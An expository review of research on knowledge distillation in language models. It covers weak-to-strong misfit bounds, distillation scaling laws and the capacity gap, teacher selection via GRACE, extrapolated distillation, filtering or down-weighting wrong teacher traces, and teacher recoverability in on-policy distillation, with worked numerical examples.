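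Suppose a teacher estimates how many hours various tanks take to empty, and the true time is proportional to the volume. The teacher's estimates start 0.4 hours too high, and it then adds another 0.3 hours when the volume in litres is odd and subtracts 0.3 when it is even. Its errors are therefore +0.7 and +0.1, with a mean square of 0.25. A student that can only fit a straight line to the volumes cannot follow the odd–even pattern, so it learns the correct line shifted up by 0.4. Its mean squared difference from the teacher's estimates is 0.3² = 0.09, and its mean squared error against the true times is 0.4² = 0.16.

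Both of this teacher's errors are systematic, but the student inherits only the one it can represent, and it inherits that one in full. In Cui and Pei's linear model, the student could represent all of the teacher's systematic error, so all of that error passed to the student.

In the tank example, the gain equals the misfit exactly. This happens whenever the student is a weighted sum of fixed features and can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues mostly tested students of this kind, training only the last layer of a network, and the gains in their plots closely match the misfit.

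They also tested the idea on real molecular data, with a well-trained network as the student and much smaller, barely trained ones as teachers. On the Lipop data set, the teacher's error minus the misfit ranged from 0.90 to 1.20 across eight teachers, while the students' errors ranged from 1.07 to 1.24. Every student's error exceeded the simple bound, which is possible because the students had limited data and probably could not represent the truth exactly. A second theorem adds error terms for both problems. The terms for limited data shrink inversely with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving them takes 16 times as much data.

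The teacher with the lowest error minus misfit produced the best student, and Charikar and colleagues suggest using this difference to choose between students. But calculating a teacher's error requires correct labels, and a developer who has those could test the students on them directly.

### When the bound gives no protection

Language models usually train with cross-entropy, not squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted mixture of k models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows. Developers normally train one large network, not a mixture of many, so even this version is only a rough guide to ordinary distillation.

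A large misfit can also mean that the student is worse than its teacher. When Charikar and colleagues made the better network the teacher and the worse one the student, the misfit showed how much accuracy the student had lost. This is usually the case in ordinary distillation, because a small student often cannot represent the true function. The larger model is not always the better one, however. When the researchers cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each, the smaller network learned better features than the larger one, and the larger network lost accuracy when the smaller one taught it.

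A large language model can represent almost any mistake its teacher makes, so its misfit could in principle fall to nearly zero. Its advantage over the teacher then depends on which mistakes it is slow to learn. Even a capable student can learn a simple rule, as the experiment with answers multiplied by 1.25 showed. A more capable student therefore helps least with systematic errors that are easy to learn, such as a wrong unit conversion.

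### How much does a better teacher help?

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied distillation in pretraining. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Some teachers were larger than their students and others smaller. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities, and the researchers scored each model by its cross-entropy on real text, where lower is better.

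The following formula predicted the students' loss to within about 1%:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses, and L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by training directly on text. The student has N parameters and trains on D tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the data.

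The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T. As the student gets larger and trains for longer, the last bracket shrinks and the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The two factors before that bracket grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to match.

With teachers of up to 2.72 billion parameters, students larger than their teacher beat it when they had enough computation. The formula never predicts this, because everything it adds to L_T is positive. It still fits well, so the margins were probably small.

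For a student of fixed size and training length, a better teacher helps at first, but beyond some point it makes the student worse, an effect called the *capacity gap*. Busbridge and colleagues explain it with a simple model, and the following is a small invented case of that model. The truth is the sum of four patterns, each with a weight of 1. The teacher and student both have limited capacity, so the squares of each one's weights can add up to at most 1. The student can represent only the first pattern.

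| Patterns the teacher can represent | Teacher's weight on each | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.17 | 3.09 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.25 |

The teacher improves by spreading its capacity over more patterns, which leaves less for the only pattern the student can learn. In experiments with small networks, giving a teacher of fixed size more training data also eventually harmed its student, so the gap does not depend only on the number of parameters.

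A developer with plenty of text can also train the student on it directly. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation gave better results when the student trained on a modest number of tokens, but direct training caught up or overtook it given enough tokens. In one set of runs, a student with 198 million parameters did better with every teacher than with direct training, while a student with 1.82 billion parameters did so only with teachers from the group trained with the most compute. If a developer needs just one student and has no teacher yet, the law predicts better results from using the whole compute budget for direct training.

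These results are about predicting web text. Most of the models scored close to chance on GSM8K and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so the law doesn't show how a teacher's reasoning accuracy limits its student's.

### Does the capacity gap matter for reasoning?

Yuetai Li and colleagues reported in 2025 that small models often learn less from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. In April 2026, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase re-examined those experiments in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* and added a missing baseline, the student's score before distillation. In most cases, training on the teachers' solutions to mathematics problems had lowered the Qwen2.5 students' scores, so the earlier comparison had mostly shown which teacher lowered them less.

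To give the students something to learn, they then chose 15 tasks on which the teachers beat the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. The tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The students had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. One experiment compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, and another compared two teachers with 32 billion parameters, one of which wrote much longer reasoning.

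Distillation helped consistently on 11 tasks in the first experiment, where the teachers differed in size, and on 10 in the second, where they differed in the length of their reasoning. The researchers counted a capacity gap when the weaker teacher produced better students at the smallest student sizes and this advantage shrank or reversed for larger students. They found this on 8 of the 11 tasks in the first experiment but on only 2 of the 10 in the second.

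Eight out of eleven is weaker evidence for the gap than it sounds, because each test had only about 100 questions and most results came from a single run. Kajitsuka and colleagues argue that noise would tend to hide a capacity gap rather than create one. That is doubtful, because if two teachers are equally good for the smallest student, chance alone will put the weaker model ahead about half the time. When they repeated four tasks with three random seeds, they found no consistent capacity gap.

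The averages are more informative. Across all 15 tasks and four student sizes, students of the 72-billion-parameter teacher averaged 67.95%, only about half a percentage point higher than the 67.49% averaged by students of the 14-billion-parameter teacher, which is about a fifth the size.

The stronger teacher helped much more when the two teachers differed greatly in accuracy. In a task about closing brackets in the right order, the larger teacher solved 90 of the training problems and the smaller one solved 49. Their students' average scores differed by 18.5 points, but by only 3.25 when both groups trained on the same problems. The larger teacher therefore helped mainly by providing more usable examples rather than better explanations.

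### Predicting the best teacher from the student's gradients

When there are many candidate teachers, a teacher's accuracy can be a very poor guide to how well its student will do. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, had 15 teachers from five model families write 16 answers to every training problem in GSM8K, at eight sampling temperatures. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each set of answers, including the wrong ones. The rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its student's was only 0.11, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The most accurate teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, produced a student that scored 44.5%, 7.7 points below the best student. Gemma teachers were accurate but wrote very terse answers, and their students did poorly.

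Panigrahi and colleagues propose a score called GRACE (Gradient Cross-validation Evaluation), which predicts how well a student will learn from a teacher before any distillation takes place. It works as follows:

1. The teacher answers 512 problems four times each, which is about a sixtieth of the full training set.
2. For each answer, the developer computes the student's gradient, the direction and size of the change that training on that answer would make. A random projection reduces it to 512 numbers, and a correction offsets the tendency of longer answers to have smaller gradients.
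3. The developer splits the problems into ten parts and checks how well the gradients in each part agree with those in the other nine.

The formula is

GRACE = (1/10) Σᵢ Tr(Σ̂₋ᵢ⁻¹ Σᵢ)

The matrix Σᵢ describes how large the gradients in part i are in each direction. Σ̂₋ᵢ describes how the gradients in the other nine parts are distributed across directions, once each is scaled to the same length. If 90% of the other parts' gradient lies in one direction and 10% in another, a gradient of length 1 adds about 1.1 to the sum when it points in the common direction and 10 when it points in the rare one. A low score is better and means that the answers call for small changes that are consistent with one another.

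For the Llama student, GRACE had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the final results, and the teacher it selected produced a student within 0.3 points of the best. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the teacher it selected for a 3-billion-parameter student produced a result 3.9 points below the best, while the most accurate teacher produced one at least 5.9 points below. GRACE also predicted the best sampling temperatures for two teachers as 0.9 and 0.5, and the actual best values were 0.8 and 0.4.

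GRACE is convenient because it needs no correct answers, but for the same reason it doesn't measure correctness. Panigrahi and colleagues point out that a teacher could get a misleadingly good score by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict and produces small gradients. A teacher that makes a consistent mistake might also score well, since similar wrong answers would push the student in similar directions. The experiments don't test this, because the teachers were ordinary models and none was made to be consistently wrong.

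These results seem to conflict with the advice of Kajitsuka and colleagues, who recommend the more accurate teacher when the difference in accuracy is large. But the two experiments differed in how much a teacher's accuracy could help the student. Kajitsuka and colleagues kept only correct solutions, so a more accurate teacher supplied more training data. In the GRACE experiments, every teacher supplied the same number of answers. The GRACE teachers also came from five model families, so they differed more in style than Kajitsuka and colleagues' two Qwen models.

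### Pushing the student past the teacher

Some recent methods try to make the student exceed its teacher deliberately. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, compare the teacher with a reference model, usually the student before distillation, and train the student to go further in the direction that leads from the reference to the teacher. With p for the teacher's probabilities and r for the reference's, the target is

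log π = log p + (λ − 1)(log p − log r) + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. At λ = 1 this is standard on-policy distillation. Above 1, the target exaggerates whatever distinguishes the teacher from the reference.

In the two-token example, suppose the correct "3,000" has these probabilities:

| Reference | Teacher | Target at λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.934 |
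| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.118 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.073 |

In the second row, the teacher is usually wrong, but less often than the reference, so extrapolating still helps. In the last row, the teacher is worse than the reference, and extrapolating amplifies its mistake. The method depends on the teacher having moved in the right direction from the reference, and checking this requires information from outside the method.

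Yang and colleagues tested it with λ = 1.25 on four sets of competition mathematics problems. One teacher was a copy of the 4-billion-parameter student that had received further training with rewards for correct answers. Another was a separate model with 30 billion parameters. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Student and teacher | Student before | Standard on-policy distillation | Extrapolation | Teacher |
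|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, same-size teacher | 15.4 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.0 |
| 4 billion, 30-billion teacher | 15.4 | 42.6 | 45.3 | 59.7 |
| 1.7 billion, 30-billion teacher | 8.8 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 59.7 |

With extrapolation, the student scored 2 points higher than the same-size teacher. Another 100 steps of reward training raised the teacher's score by only 0.9 points, so stopping the teacher's training too early doesn't fully explain the student's lead. The student also beat its same-size teacher in programming, 62.1% to 61.2%.

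These margins are small. The researchers picked λ = 1.25 after trying several values on the same benchmarks, which slightly favours their method. Students also wrote longer answers as λ rose, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning per problem. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and performance fell. Yang and colleagues attribute this to students exploiting tokens where the ratio between teacher and reference is misleadingly large.

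Extrapolation helped with the 30-billion-parameter teacher, but the students still scored 14 and 34 points below it. The 4-billion-parameter student did better with the weaker, same-size teacher than with the larger one. The same-size teacher started as a copy of the student, so the student could represent what that teacher had learned.

Later work has found similar limits. Song and Zheng describe γOPD, a method that gives each token credit for its effect on later tokens and also uses a verifier. Its students can outperform teachers of the same size, but a student smaller than its teacher still performs worse than its teacher. They also cite a constructed counterexample in which a training step towards the teacher lowers the student's reward, even though the teacher earns a higher average reward than the student.

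Another method in the survey, W2S-OPD, also uses weak teachers to train a strong student. It adds the difference between the preferences of two small models, one better than the other, to the preferences of a larger student. Both small models can be weaker than the student, because the student learns from the difference between them and does not copy either one.

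## Should problems the teacher gets wrong be removed from the training data?

Even the best available teacher gets some problems wrong. A developer who has the correct answers can discard the teacher's traces whose final answers don't match them. This filter takes very little work, leaves the training method unchanged, and adds information from outside the teacher. Kajitsuka and colleagues describe it as part of the general procedure for distilling written reasoning.

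Removing the problems the teacher gets wrong makes only a small difference in most experiments, and in some it makes the student worse. This is surprising, because a student of the teacher that sometimes drops the minus sign would then never train on the wrong answer "60 minutes".

### Conflicting results

Panigrahi and colleagues compared ways of choosing a teacher by training students on all 16 of a teacher's answers to each GSM8K problem, right or wrong. To check that decision, they also trained students on only the correct answers, drawn with repetition until there were 16 again. Across 15 teachers and four sampling temperatures, the 1-billion-parameter Llama students did better without this filtering. The paper also cites 2025 work by Etash Guha and colleagues, who found that filtering made little difference.

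This comparison kept the number of training examples the same but not their variety. If a teacher solved a problem once in 16 attempts, the filtered data contained that one solution 16 times, and a student making the paper's usual four passes would have seen it 64 times. The unfiltered student saw 16 separate attempts, 15 of them wrong. If a teacher never solved a problem, there was no correct solution to copy, so the problem was presumably left out. The filtered students may have done worse because of the repetition and the missing problems, rather than because wrong answers are useful.

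Kajitsuka and colleagues measured the cost of missing problems more directly. Their students normally trained on every problem that their own teacher had solved. In an extra experiment, the researchers kept a problem only if both of the teachers they were comparing had solved it, as earlier researchers had done to put the teachers on an equal footing. Average accuracy over 15 reasoning tasks and four sizes of student fell for every teacher:

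| Teacher | Training examples removed | Change in students' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 4.8% | −1.78 points |
| 32 billion, short reasoning | 6.7% | −3.16 points |
| 32 billion, long reasoning | 7.0% | −2.97 points |
| 72 billion parameters | 12.7% | −3.61 points |

Every solution that this filter removed had a correct final answer, so the experiment measures the harm from losing good data but does not measure the benefit of removing errors. Performance fell surprisingly far, given that for the 14-billion-parameter teacher the filter removed only 85 of 1,769 examples, fewer than six per task. Kajitsuka and colleagues attribute the losses to the smaller amount of data. But one of the two teachers had failed each of the removed problems, so they were probably harder than the rest, which may have made them more valuable. Most of these results come from single training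 runs, though chance is unlikely to explain a fall in all four averages.

For a test of the ordinary filter, which removes only wrong answers, there is Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*. Their teacher, GPT-5.1, followed a solution outline from a small bank of reusable ones, so that similar problems got similar solutions. Students trained on these solutions whether or not the final answers were right. The teacher's answers were wrong on 5.0% of the GSM8K problems, 11.7% of AQUA (multiple-choice mathematics) and 25.2% of MATH. The researchers trained filtered students for AQUA and MATH, and these are the average scores over ten runs:

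| Test | Student | All solutions | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA | Llama, 8 billion | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| AQUA | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 74.8% | 74.3% |
| MATH | Llama, 8 billion | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| MATH | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 59.7% | 60.4% |

The AQUA test has only 254 questions, so the largest difference in the table amounts to four or five questions. All ten runs used the same random seed and differed only because the hardware does not give exactly repeatable results. When Yang and colleagues trained filtered students with ten other seeds, the AQUA averages were 68.4% and 75.2%, higher than the *unfiltered* scores in the table. They did not train unfiltered students with those seeds, so filtering could either raise or lower AQUA scores. On MATH, where the results are steadier, removing a quarter of the training data did no harm and may have helped the smaller student slightly.

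### A filter that seemed to work

The most favourable result comes from *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Khan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ways to prepare distillation data. It compared three filters using an 8-billion-parameter Llama student. The first kept traces in which the teacher's answer was correct, the second kept problems the student had got wrong, and the third kept traces that a separate language model judged to be good. The table shows the average score on seven text benchmarks and the score on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites.

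| Training data | Text average | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| All the teacher's traces | 41.8% | 22.8% |
| Teacher's answer correct | 44.7% | 14.7% |
| Student's own answer wrong | 43.9% | 27.6% |
| Approved by a judge model | 41.0% | 15.6% |

The paper compares the filters with an unfiltered score of 42.8%, but that figure is identical on every benchmark to the score of students trained on answers without reasoning. Compared with the proper baseline of 41.8%, checking the teacher's answers raised the score by 2.9 points, with gains on all seven text benchmarks. On WebArena, the same filter lowered the score by 8 points. Teachers often fail at long tasks on websites, so the filter may have left too little data.

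Another of the paper's experiments casts doubt on the text result. Zhang and colleagues also trained the same student on half of the unfiltered traces and tested it on four of the seven benchmarks. It averaged 65.3%, compared with 49.3% when trained on all of the traces and 53.3% when the data was filtered by checking the teacher's answers. Halving the data without checking any answers therefore helped much more than filtering did, so any filter that shrinks this data set might look useful.

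The undistilled student averaged 45.9% on the full set of seven when asked to reason step by step, higher than the average for any of the three filters. Much like the earlier experiments that Kajitsuka and colleagues criticised, this comparison mainly shows which filter harmed the student least.

### What a filter removes besides mistakes

Removing the problems the teacher gets wrong changes the mix of problems as well as their number. Suppose that half of 1,000 problems are easy and half are hard, and that the teacher solves 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. The filter leaves 475 easy problems and 200 hard ones, so the share of hard problems falls from 50% to about 30%. The student then gets less practice on hard problems than on easy ones, though it probably needs more.

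If the teacher's error is systematic, filtering can remove a whole category of problems. The teacher that treats every tank as emptying at a constant rate gets every problem about a tank draining through a hole wrong, so the filter deletes all of them. Its student no longer trains on the wrong answers, but it doesn't learn the right method either. Because it has seen only constant-rate problems, it may well make the same mistake anyway and divide 3,000 by 30.

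Unstable errors are easier to deal with, because the developer can ask the teacher the same question again. A teacher that solves a problem one time in ten has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. Sampling more often on hard problems can restore much of the original mix of problems, as long as the teacher is sometimes right.

Filtering by final answer also discards correct work that came before a mistake. The teacher that drops the minus sign has already converted 3 cubic metres to 3,000 litres correctly, and a student could learn the conversion from that trace. In a long solution with one late slip, nearly all the tokens may be good training targets. This may partly explain why the students that Kopiczko and colleagues trained improved even when every training trace ended in a wrong answer, although they seem to have gained mainly by learning to finish.

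### What a filter lets through

Some faulty solutions end in the right answer. A teacher might wrongly write that a tank holds 300 litres and loses 3 litres a minute, but correctly conclude that it empties in 100 minutes because the two mistakes cancel. The filter keeps this trace, and the student trains on both mistakes.

Lucky guesses are a bigger problem when there are few possible answers. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the teacher, GPT-5.1, got 19.3% of the true-or-false questions in StrategyQA wrong. If all of those errors were coin-flip guesses, it would have guessed correctly on about as many other questions, and those lucky traces would make up about 24% (19.3/80.7) of the filtered data. The real share is probably lower, since models can also be confidently wrong. But even with a perfect answer key, filtering would remove only about half of the guesses.

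Asking the teacher the same question repeatedly makes this worse. If a teacher guesses at random whether a statement is true, at least one of four guesses will be correct 94% of the time, and the developer will store the reasoning that came with it. The rare-disease teacher is an extreme case because it was given the diagnosis, and fixing its traces required deleting the harmful phrase.

Catching faulty reasoning requires reading it, and Zhang and colleagues used a judge model to do this in their benchmark. In a test on 100 traces, the judge's decisions agreed well with those of human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). But the students trained on its selections did worst of all on the text benchmarks. The agreement test used GPT-4o as the judge, while the paper lists an older model, Llama 2, as the judge for text, so the good agreement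 may not apply to the filter used for those students.

### Keeping doubtful problems at a lower weight

A filter gives each problem a training weight of 1 or 0. Ai and colleagues tried weights in between, in offline on-policy distillation. In that method, the student trains on its own solutions with token-by-token guidance from the teacher, and the teacher's failed solution comes from a separate attempt that isn't in the training data. Removing a problem the teacher gets wrong therefore removes the student's solution and the teacher's guidance on it, some of which may be good.

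The best way to find out would be to have the teacher continue from many points in each trajectory and count how often it reaches the right answer. That would measure recoverability directly, but generating so many continuations would use up most of the computation that offline training saves. Ai and colleagues use a cheaper signal. In their main experiment in mathematics, the teacher had 8 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the procedure was:

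1. The student writes one solution to each of 17,398 problems, and the developer stores the teacher's probabilities for it. A frozen copy of the student at this point is called ρ.
2. The teacher writes its own solution to each problem, and a verifier checks the final answers. The teacher passes on 12,568 problems and fails on 4,830.
3. A copy of the student trains only on the stored trajectories for the 12,568 problems that the teacher solved. The result is called π₊.
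4. For the other 4,830 trajectories, both models compute the probability of every token that the student wrote. The score of the token aₜ in state sₜ is

ℓₜ = log π₊(aₜ | sₜ) − log ρ(aₜ | sₜ)

5. A fixed rule uses these scores to sort the 4,830 trajectories into low, middle and high groups, with weights of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35.
6. Training starts again from ρ on all 17,398 trajectories. The loss on each trajectory from a failed problem is multiplied by its weight, and the rest count in full.

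If training on solved problems raises the probability of the token "3,000" from 0.5 to 0.6, the token's score is log 1.2, or about 0.18. If the probability of "300" falls from 0.5 to 0.4, its score is about −0.22. To limit the influence of single tokens, the method restricts scores to between −4 and 4 and averages them over windows of 33 tokens. A trajectory goes into the high group if its average score is at least half a standard deviation above the mean for failed problems and its scores are reasonably steady. It goes into the low group if its average is half a standard deviation below the mean, or if its scores vary unusually widely.

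The method gives one weight to the whole trajectory because a low score may mark the token where the student went wrong, which is where the teacher's correction is most useful. Weighting tokens separately would weaken those corrections.

### What the score measures

Ai and colleagues call the score "learnability" and interpret a high value as a sign that learning from solved problems encourages the student's trajectory. However, the average score was negative in all three groups (−0.137 in the low group, −0.107 in the middle and −0.073 in the high). Training on solved problems made even the high-group trajectories less likely, by roughly 7% per token, compared with 13% in the low group.

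Negative averages are what one should expect. The model ρ wrote these trajectories, and if it sampled from its ordinary probabilities, the expected score at any state is

Σₐ ρ(a) log [π₊(a) / ρ(a)] = −KL(ρ ‖ π₊)

which can never be positive. On average, then, the score is high where the extra training changed the student least. That could happen because the student was already solving the problem sensibly, or because the solved problems had nothing to teach it about this one. Ai and colleagues make clear that the score doesn't measure whether the teacher's targets are correct.

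Their examples do suggest that it captures something useful. Some trajectories in the high group contain complete solutions to problems that the teacher failed, while those in the low group often stall or keep restarting. But at least half of the trajectories in every group ran to the 4,096-token limit, so many of them probably stopped before reaching an answer.

### How much do the weights help?

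Ai and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter student on three sets of competition problems, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, with different weights for the problems that the teacher had failed:

| Weight on failed problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (1) | 66.4% | 58.0% | 40.5% | 55.0% |
| Zero (filtering) | 67.1% | 59.6% | 39.7% | 55.5% |
| The same reduced weight for all (0.25) | 68.7% | 59.3% | 41.1% | 56.4% |
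| Graded (0.15, 0.25 or 0.35) | 69.1% | 60.0% | 42.1% | 57.1% |

The order is what we would expect if failed problems still contain some useful guidance, but the differences are very small. Each of the three tests has 30 problems, and the student answered each problem 32 times, so an average covers 2,880 answers. The gap of 0.7 points between the last two rows is about 20 answers. Random variation in the sampled answers could alone give the difference between two averages a standard error of up to 1.3 points. Differences between training runs would add more variation, and Ai and colleagues report no repeated runs.

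The graded weights average 0.24, so the constant weight of 0.25 is a fair comparison. Their advantage over it could easily be chance, and it also depended on where the boundaries between the groups lay. One alternative set of boundaries gave an average of 56.9%, and another gave 56.4%, no better than the constant weight of 0.25. Constant weights of 0.15 and 0.50 gave 56.6% and 56.3%.

The evidence for somewhat reducing the weight of problems the teacher gets wrong is stronger, because all three constant weights beat both full weight and zero. But all three are compared with the same two runs, and bad luck in those two would produce the same pattern. The half-point gap between full weight and zero is almost no evidence about whether filtering helps.

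The other results in the paper are more persuasive. Ai and colleagues compared graded weights with full weight for two sizes of student, in both mathematics and programming. Students trained with graded weights scored higher in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.7 points. Those ten comparisons come from only four pairs of training runs, though, and graded weights would do better in all four pairs by chance one time in 16.

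The programming results also make it unclear why the method works. The training problems had no unit tests, so the teacher succeeded if it finished normally and produced one complete, syntactically valid Python program in the required format, even if the program computed the wrong thing. Yet the larger student gained 1.7 to 1.8 points on the two programming tests, about as much as it did in mathematics. Formatting failures may be a rough sign of problems that are too hard for the teacher, or the lower weights may help for some reason unrelated to the teacher's errors. Giving the same weights to randomly chosen problems would help separate these explanations, but the paper has no such control.

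Computing the scores requires the extra round of training in step 3, which raises compute from 10.6 to 22.0 GPU hours. A constant weight needs no extra training and gained 1.4 points over full weight, compared with 2.1 points using the scores. On this evidence, a developer who has already checked the teacher's answers might reasonably try a constant weight of about 0.25 first.

### When filtering is the right choice

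The argument for a weight of zero is stronger in ordinary offline distillation, where the student trains on text the teacher wrote and learns to write the same wrong answers. It is strongest when the mistakes follow a consistent rule, like the percentage answers multiplied by 1.25, because those mistakes do not average out. Scattered mistakes do less harm, so removing them helps less.

The developer also needs a data set large enough to lose some problems. Removing a quarter of 10,000 MATH solutions did no visible harm, but students trained on little more than a hundred examples per task did worse when a handful were removed. With a small data set, it makes sense to sample the teacher again on the problems it failed before discarding them. If the teacher fails a whole category every time, filtering stops the student from copying the mistake, but the developer needs another source for the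 correct method.

A fair test of a filter would compare it with removing the same number of examples at random, using several training seeds. It would also include separate results for the kinds of problem the filter removed most often, since a loss on those may not show in the overall average.

All of this depends on the verifier, which can also be wrong. Ai and colleagues used an older version of their verifier for the smaller student than for the larger one. With the same teacher and the same 17,398 problems, the older version recorded 9,984 failures and the newer one 4,830. If the newer version is right, more than half of the failures recorded by the older one were probably correct solutions. The error rate of 25.2% on MATH is also suspiciously high for a model as strong as GPT-5.1. Yang and colleagues' published prompt asks for a numerical answer, but many answers in MATH are formulas,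 so the verifier may have rejected some correct solutions because of their format.

Many tasks have no verifier. A majority vote among the teacher's samples is no substitute, because it keeps the teacher's systematic errors, and a judge model can make the same mistakes as the teacher. A developer distilling medical advice or legal drafting could pay experts to check a few hundred responses to estimate the teacher's error rate, but the mistakes in the unchecked responses would stay in the training data.

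## Does supervising the student's own attempts remove the dependence on the teacher?

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own attempts. This is meant to teach the student how to continue from its own mistakes, which filtering bad solutions out of a stored data set can't do.

Supervising the student's own attempts, known as on-policy distillation, often works better than training on the teacher's own text. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the two with the same teacher and the same problems. A student with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 34.1% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 46.7% after training on the teacher's solutions, and 50.1% after on-policy distillation. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, the averages were 16.4%, 23.8% and 34.8%. Sriraman and colleagues also proved an advantage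 for on-policy data when the teacher's errors are random noise.

The student still depends on the teacher. It learns the teacher's systematic errors, and the method also relies on the teacher's recoverability, which is how accurately the teacher continues a partial solution that the student wrote.

### How often the teacher recovers

The researchers measured recoverability with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 as the teacher. The student, a Qwen3-1.7B model that had already gone through 80 steps of on-policy distillation, attempted 900 mathematics problems once each. The researchers randomly chose 150 correct attempts and 150 incorrect ones that had reached a final answer, and cut each attempt at seven paragraph breaks spaced about an eighth of its length apart. The teacher and the student each wrote 16 continuations from every cut and 16 more from the beginning of the problem.

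| Student's attempts | Teacher's accuracy from the beginning | Teacher's accuracy from the last cut | Student's accuracy, beginning to last cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 correct | at least 0.93 | at least 0.93 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| 85 incorrect, on problems the teacher solves at least half the time | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.34 to 0.10 |
| 65 incorrect, on problems the teacher solves less often | 0.14 | 0.05 | not given |

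The teacher did well on correct attempts at every cut, so the length of the partial solution doesn't explain the fall from 0.82 to 0.29, but its mistakes probably do. The teacher reached the student's particular wrong answer in only 1% of its continuations from the beginning of those 85 problems, but in 35% from the last cut, which is half of its failures there.

When the researchers repeated the test with the 0.6-billion-parameter student, the teacher's accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.38. The share of continuations ending in the student's wrong answer rose only from zero to 15%, so most of the teacher's failures took other forms.

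These failures affect a large part of the training data. Incorrect attempts contained 61% of the training tokens, and 53% of those tokens came at points where the teacher's accuracy was below 0.2, so this group makes up about a third of all training tokens. It includes both problems where the student's mistake misled the teacher and problems the teacher could rarely solve anyway.

The teacher's guidance can still help when recoverability is low. At the last cut, the teacher reached the right answer 29% of the time and the student 10%, so a student that copied the teacher perfectly from that point would almost triple its success rate.

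### The teacher can often find the mistake

The researchers also showed the teacher the same partial solutions in numbered paragraphs and asked it to list the errors, without giving it the correct answer. A second model, Qwen3-8B, had the answer and judged 73% to 81% of the listed errors to be real. The share was about the same where the teacher rarely recovered (73%) as where it nearly always did (74%).

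This is good evidence that a teacher can follow a mistake it is able to recognise, but it doesn't show that the teacher's ability to find errors stays constant. Partial solutions that ruin the teacher's continuation probably contain more errors, which makes a listed error more likely to be real. The judge also accepted sentences that only repeated an earlier wrong result, and the test did not count errors the teacher missed.

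The contrast may be partly due to how the researchers presented the student's text. When the teacher continued an attempt, the text appeared in the same turn as the continuation, as if the teacher had written it, but when the teacher looked for errors, the instructions described the text as a student's work.

An experiment on agents also suggests that it matters which parts of the training text the student writes. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) trained three models on four kinds of interactive task. Each model's teacher was a copy of itself given extra written guidance about the task. They separately varied who took the earlier actions and who wrote the text of the current one. The success rate was highest in 10 of 12 settings when the student took the earlier actions and the teacher wrote the current one, and lowest in all 12 when the student did both.

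A separate test by Gao and colleagues suggests why. After an uncorrected student error, an 8-billion-parameter teacher wrote an appropriate action 80.2% of the time when it wrote the whole action itself, but 56.2% of the time when it had to continue from the student's reasoning and half of the student's command. Still, mixing in some fully student-written data helped.

### Criticise, rewrite, score

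CriticOPD, the method that the recoverability researchers propose, makes use of the teacher's ability to find errors. It handles correct attempts by standard on-policy distillation. For an incorrect attempt, or one that runs out of space, the procedure is:

1. The teacher reads the attempt along with the correct answer, and lists each error with a short explanation of how to fix it.
2. The developer keeps the attempt up to the end of the paragraph with the last listed error and discards the rest.
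3. The student writes a new ending with the critique and the correct answer in view.
4. The teacher scores every token of the new ending, also with the critique and the answer in view.
5. The student trains on the new ending without seeing either.

With c for the critique and h for the text so far, the training signal for a token a is

A = log p(a | h, c) − log π(a | h)

where p is the teacher's probability and π the student's. Suppose the student has written "3 cubic metres is 300 litres" and its new ending starts with "Wait". The student gives that word a probability of 0.05 without the critique. If the teacher gives it 0.02 without the critique, the signal would be log(0.02/0.05), or about −0.9, and training would discourage the correction. If the critique raises the teacher's probability to 0.6, the signal becomes about +2.5.

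The average effect on real text was smaller. At each of 132 cuts, the researchers compared a passage that corrected the error with one that continued it. The teacher's signal favoured the correction by 0.24 per token even without the critique, and by 1.47 with it.

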